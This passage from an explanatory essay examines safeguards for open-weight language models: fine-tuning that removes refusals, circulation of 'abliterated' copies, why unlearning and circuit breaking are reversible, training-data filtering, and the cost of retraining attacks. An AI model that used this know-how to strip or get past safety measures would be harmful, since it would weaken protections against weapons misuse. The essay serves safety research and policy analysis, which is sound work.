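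Anthropic is right about classifiers, but verification has a similar weakness. It can confirm where a person works but not what the work is for, and the bird flu researcher was at a credible institution. A verification programme would probably have rejected many of these users because of their country, along with colleagues there who are developing vaccines. Those scientists would still have a reason to use resellers, or to download an open-weight model and run it where the model's developer can't monitor them.

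## Open-weight models: removing the knowledge instead of refusing

Bans, classifiers and identity checks work only while a model stays on its developer's servers. A developer can publish filters along with an open-weight model, but the person running it can leave them out. The only protection left is whatever training built into the parameters, and that person can change those too.

### Refusals after a download

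Researchers have shown since 2023 that a little further training removes a model's refusals. OpenAI confirmed this on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models it released in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that further training brought the model's refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero while largely preserving its scores on general benchmarks.

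Most people don't have to do the retraining themselves, because others publish altered copies. Amazon released its open-weight model Ergo on December 1, 2026, under a licence that forbids users to bypass its safeguards. A day later, *Amazon Ergo* (2026), an article on the German technology site KIberblick, reported that versions with the safeguards bypassed were already circulating on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. A pilot benchmark by Tech Against Terrorism, described in CTC Sentinel (2026), a West Point journal on terrorism, found almost no guardrails on "abliterated" models, which are copies altered to remove their refusals.

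An open-weight model's refusal rate is therefore of little use, except for predicting how the model will respond to people who use the official copy unmodified. What the model can do once it has stopped refusing matters much more.

### Unlearning, and why the knowledge came back

If a model lacked the knowledge, retraining it to stop refusing would not expose any. Researchers first tried to remove the knowledge from finished models, a method called *unlearning*. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is fairly harmless in itself but close to what a weapon-maker would need. Each question has four options, so a model without the knowledge should score about 25%.

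They also introduced an unlearning method called RMU, which adjusts the model to minimise

loss = ‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α ‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

Here h is the internal state of the model being changed and h₀ is that of the original model. On hazardous text, x_f, the loss pushes h towards a meaningless pattern with a random direction u and a size set by c. On ordinary text, x_r, it keeps h close to h₀, and α sets the balance between the two. A later method, *circuit breaking*, instead pushes h on hazardous text towards a direction at right angles to h₀.

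This loss does not require the model to erase the facts. The model only has to scramble its internal state when it processes hazardous text, and a small change can do that while leaving the stored knowledge nearly intact. In 2023, Jain and colleagues described such a change as a "wrapper" that surrounds the model's remaining abilities and that further training can quickly remove.

The best evidence for this comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which took models protected by circuit breaking and retrained them on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats. The protection quickly stopped working. The articles didn't teach the models the answers, so the answers must already have been in the parameters. Even a company that adapts such a model to its own documents could remove the safeguard by accident.

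### Keeping the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues, who work at the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, tried to stop models from learning the dangerous material in the first place. They built a filter for training documents that works much like Anthropic's cascade for conversations:

1. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats. The filter searches every training document for these terms and keeps any document with fewer than two of them. This cheap search cleared about 91.6% of the main training data.
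2. A small classifier reads the documents that the search flagged. It keeps those that look like ordinary science and removes the rest.

The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips. The classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the computing power needed to train a model.

They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. For the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed everything the keyword search had flagged: 8.42% of the main data and 9.36% of a final batch rich in specialised text. For a milder version, they used the classifier on the final batch and removed 4.96% of it. The classifier had therefore classified nearly half of the flagged text in that batch as harmless.

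A model can score 46% on the original biology questions in WMDP by always choosing the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models scored no better than chance on this harder version. They scored lower than an unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version, but circuit breaking lowered scores further.

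Tests of common sense, reading comprehension and 53 academic subjects outside biology showed no noticeable loss. The effect on legitimate biology is harder to judge because O'Brien and colleagues tested school and college biology but left out virology and medical genetics, where a medical student would be most likely to notice the missing documents. They excluded both subjects because they overlapped too much with WMDP.

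### How much retraining the filter withstood

O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own models by retraining them on the documents that had supplied the key terms. The retraining ran for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, where a step is one adjustment of the parameters. Earlier safeguards had generally failed within a few hundred steps, and often within a few dozen.

| Test | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
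|---|---|---|
| Retraining on threat-related biology | Resists for up to 10,000 steps | Fails more than ten times sooner |
| Retraining on unrelated text | No change | Fails quickly |
| Answer supplied in the prompt | Fails | Resists |
| Retraining and a supplied answer together | Fails | Fails |

Withstanding ten thousand steps is a large improvement, but running that many takes little work. The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost under $150 at an assumed price of $4 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone equipped to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at very little extra cost.

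One argument is that an attacker's main difficulty would be getting the text needed to retrain the model. WMDP reports a cost of more than $200,000 for its questions and documents, which concern fairly harmless material. Someone assembling a dangerous collection would need expert help, and an expert who can tell which documents matter needs the model less. This argument is persuasive for novices but weaker for a state laboratory, which already has the documents. It also weakens for everyone once a single person posts a good collection or a retrained model online.

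### Text the user supplies

A filtered model hasn't learned the dangerous facts, but it can still use them if they appear in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. A model connected to a search engine could find such text by itself.

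Circuit breaking helped here because it interferes with the processing of hazardous text wherever it comes from. Models with both protections also withstood some other attacks better than models with only one. But no model withstood retraining combined with a supplied passage.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a filtered model with a search tool offers little uplift, since a person who has the tool could use it without the model. But the novice study by Zhang and colleagues suggests that much of AI's benefit lies in finding the right source. If so, filtering removes useful help from a model that can't search, but adding a search tool may restore much of it.

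A closed-model developer could take advantage of this limit by training one filtered model and connecting it to a restricted biology library only for verified scientists. If anyone else jailbroke the model, it would still lack the knowledge to answer, which is a much stronger safeguard than a refusal.

### Knowledge, tendencies and skills

Filtering has worked less well against other kinds of harm. When researchers filtered out toxic and generally harmful text, their models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as a willingness to comply or rudeness, which requires no special knowledge.

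By the same reasoning, filtering should help less with cyberattacks than with biology. Finding a flaw in a program takes general programming skill, which a developer could hardly remove from a coding model. OpenAI's results for gpt-oss are consistent with this. Most of the model's failures on hacking tests came from poor time management, clumsy tool use and stopping too soon, and few came from gaps in its security knowledge.

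OpenAI's results also suggest that removing only part of the relevant text has little effect. OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, an OpenAI model without that reduction. A model will probably still learn a fact if it appears in fifty training documents instead of a hundred. O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything their keywords caught, which is probably why their filter had a much clearer effect.

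*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) supports filtering the training data and suggests improving on it by also training the model to be worse at predicting unwanted text while it learns everything else. The paper used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. To bring a one-billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone. Larger models had a better trade-off between this protection and their other abilities.

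*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work by Rathi and Radford, who found that filtering reduced unwanted knowledge more in larger models, although larger models might have been expected to work out missing facts from related ones. The finding covers models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Ergo has 1.1 trillion, about 600 times as many, so applying the finding to it is a long extrapolation.

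Developers of specialised biology models already rely on filtering. The training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other complex organisms. Other researchers have since improved some of its dual-use abilities by retraining it on the missing genomes. Viral genomes are much easier to collect than expert writing about weapons, so the shortage of data that protects a filtered language model may not protect a DNA model.

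### Retraining a model to be dangerous before releasing it

A developer who can't rely on refusals can still test how dangerous a model would be without them. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI simulated a skilled attacker who had good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who couldn't build such a model from scratch. It removed the model's refusals and trained one version further on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking challenges.

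On questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, the released model scored zero because it refused them all. The retrained model scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%, but it scored far below experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. OpenAI also compared the retrained model with o3, a closed model it had rated below its High level for biology. The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one internal test, lower on the other three, and about the same on SecureBio's tests.

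Retraining for cyberattacks achieved much less. The model had never refused the hacking tests, so refusals were not hiding any ability. Like o3, it failed the test on every simulated network unless it received hints.

This test is far better than counting refusals, because OpenAI had better training methods than almost any attacker. The test could still have underestimated the danger. Wallace and colleagues say their training sets were small and their tools fairly simple, and that an attacker might gain more by restoring the biology documents OpenAI filtered out.

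### Marginal risk

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions that OpenAI considered in deciding to release the models. The first was whether an attacker could bring the model up to the High level in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. OpenAI's internal safety board concluded that even OpenAI's own retraining had not done so. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, OpenAI found another open model that already scored about as well.

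The second question is about *marginal risk*, the danger a release adds beyond what people can already do. If an attacker can download an equally capable model today, withholding a new one protects nobody and deprives honest users of it. OpenAI's comparison was also fairly strict, because it retrained only its own model. Rival models would probably have scored higher with the same retraining, so the comparison likely overstated the risk gpt-oss added.

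The trouble is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose that a score of 70 on some test marks serious danger, that the best open model scores 50, and that developers may release anything that improves on the best by no more than three points. After seven releases the best open model scores

50 + 7 × 3 = 71,

and nobody has broken the rule. Wallace and colleagues warn of this possibility and say that developers should consider absolute risk too.

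The baseline for measuring marginal risk has already moved. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with Kimi K2 and other models in 2025, and Reflection compared its Beam model with the newer Kimi K3 in 2026. Each choice was reasonable, since attackers could get these models at the time. But a developer who assesses only marginal risk never has to consider whether Kimi K3 was itself safe to release.

A fixed limit, such as OpenAI's High level, would stop this drift, but only among developers who accept it. If one company holds back a model and a competitor publishes an equivalent a month later, the first company has delayed the harm by a month. A better rule would keep the fixed limit and let a developer exceed it only by showing, with retrained versions of both models, that an equally dangerous model is already available. Developers could still race to match the least careful among them, but it would at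 least be clear who had raised the risk.

### How far open models trail closed ones

How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones determines how long a safeguard on a closed model can keep an ability out of reach. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at about four months. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses a different index, puts the lag at nearly ten months around December 2024 and between two and three and a half months by mid-2026.

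The gap looks wider on tests that developers can't see. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones, but eight to ten months on private ones. The scores that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo show a similar pattern:

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Ergo (open) | Mistral Large 4 (open) | Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | GPT-6 Astra (closed) |
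|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (public, coding) | 77.9 | 74.2 | 59.1 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science (public) | 35.7 | 21.3 | 3.1 | 61.2 | 67.9 |
| Amazon's private software test | 58.6 | 65.4 | 39.4 | 85.3 | 80.8 |
| Amazon's private test of very long tasks | 13.1 | 20.5 | 7.5 | 60.1 | 44.9 |

The two best open models beat both closed ones on DeepSWE but are well behind them on Amazon's private tests. Amazon had a reason to choose tests that suited Ergo, but no obvious reason to favor its closed competitors, so the gap on the last two rows is probably real.

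None of these tests measures knowledge of weapons, but a lag of a few months would leave developers little time to prepare for open models that have it. OpenAI began treating ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology in July 2025. If biology kept pace with general ability, an open model of about the same standard would have appeared by May 2026 even with a lag of ten months, and its refusals would have lasted only until someone retrained it. OpenAI's rating was a precaution, so this doesn't show that dangerous open models exist.

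Dangerous abilities may lag further behind than general ones. TechInformed reports that the British and American governments tested Kimi K3 on exploiting flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Kimi K3 did not get V8 to run arbitrary code in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models in the comparison did so in 20 on average.

The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 may have learned largely from Claude's answers. Those answers would have contained little about advanced hacking, because Anthropic's classifiers block requests for it. If this hypothesis is right, the filters around a closed model also filter the training data of open models that imitate it. This filtering would offer less protection in biology, where much of the knowledge is in published papers.

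### What recent releases offer

Amazon's general safety policy, which applies to Ergo, promises appropriate safeguards for any model that could guide malicious actors in developing and deploying CBRN weapons. Refusals would hardly be an appropriate safeguard for a model that anyone can download, since people bypassed Ergo's safeguards within a day. Amazon would have to filter the training data thoroughly or keep the parameters private. Releasing Ergo openly is consistent with the policy only if Amazon judged the model to be below that capability threshold or had removed the knowledge.

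Moonshot published Kimi K3's parameters after the government tests had shown that its cyber safeguards were weak, and FAR.AI found that disguised requests still get past the refusals of its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. These results concern refusals, which a determined user would remove anyway. To judge the danger of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Mistral Large 4 or Ergo, outsiders would need to know how well each model does on biology tests after retraining. OpenAI published such results for gpt-oss.

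A model's size gives some protection for now. According to KIberblick, the smallest official version of Ergo is 626 gigabytes and needs at least four or eight data-centre chips, depending on the chip type. Few novices own such hardware, but anyone can rent it, and people can make smaller models that keep much of a large one's ability.

Once a model's weights are published, governments also have few options. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints. An order like the one that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June would not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

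### The case for releasing models openly

Open models have large benefits, some of them for safety. Much of what outsiders know about why refusals fail comes from open models, because Arditi and colleagues needed the parameters to find a refusal direction, and Ye and colleagues needed them to run their probes. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models so that others could study how a model that never learned something differs from one that learned it but doesn't reveal it.

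Open weights also make users less dependent on the developer. A hospital can keep patient records on its own machines, and a company can adapt a model to its own data without asking permission. A biologist whose questions trigger a closed model's filters every day can work without interruption, and a vaccine researcher in a country that closed services exclude can use an open model instead. Open release also keeps a few companies from deciding alone who may use advanced AI and for what.

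These benefits are strongest for ordinary work, and most of them don't depend on the model knowing how to build a weapon. A well-filtered open model would keep nearly all of them, but researchers in the filtered fields would have to supply their own papers or apply for access to a closed model. For biology, filtering seems better than either publishing everything or publishing nothing, provided that it still works in models far larger than the ones researchers have tested.

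Developers could also misuse filtering. Another paper titled *Position*, from August 2026, argues that alignment researchers are unintentionally building tools for censors. A keyword filter can remove a historical event as easily as it removes virology, and a more sophisticated filter can remove a point of view. Users can see a refusal and object to it, but they may never notice that a subject is missing from a model's training data. Developers could reduce this danger by publishing the subjects they filter, the method they use and the share of documents they remove. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtering code and those figures, and withheld only the removed documents.
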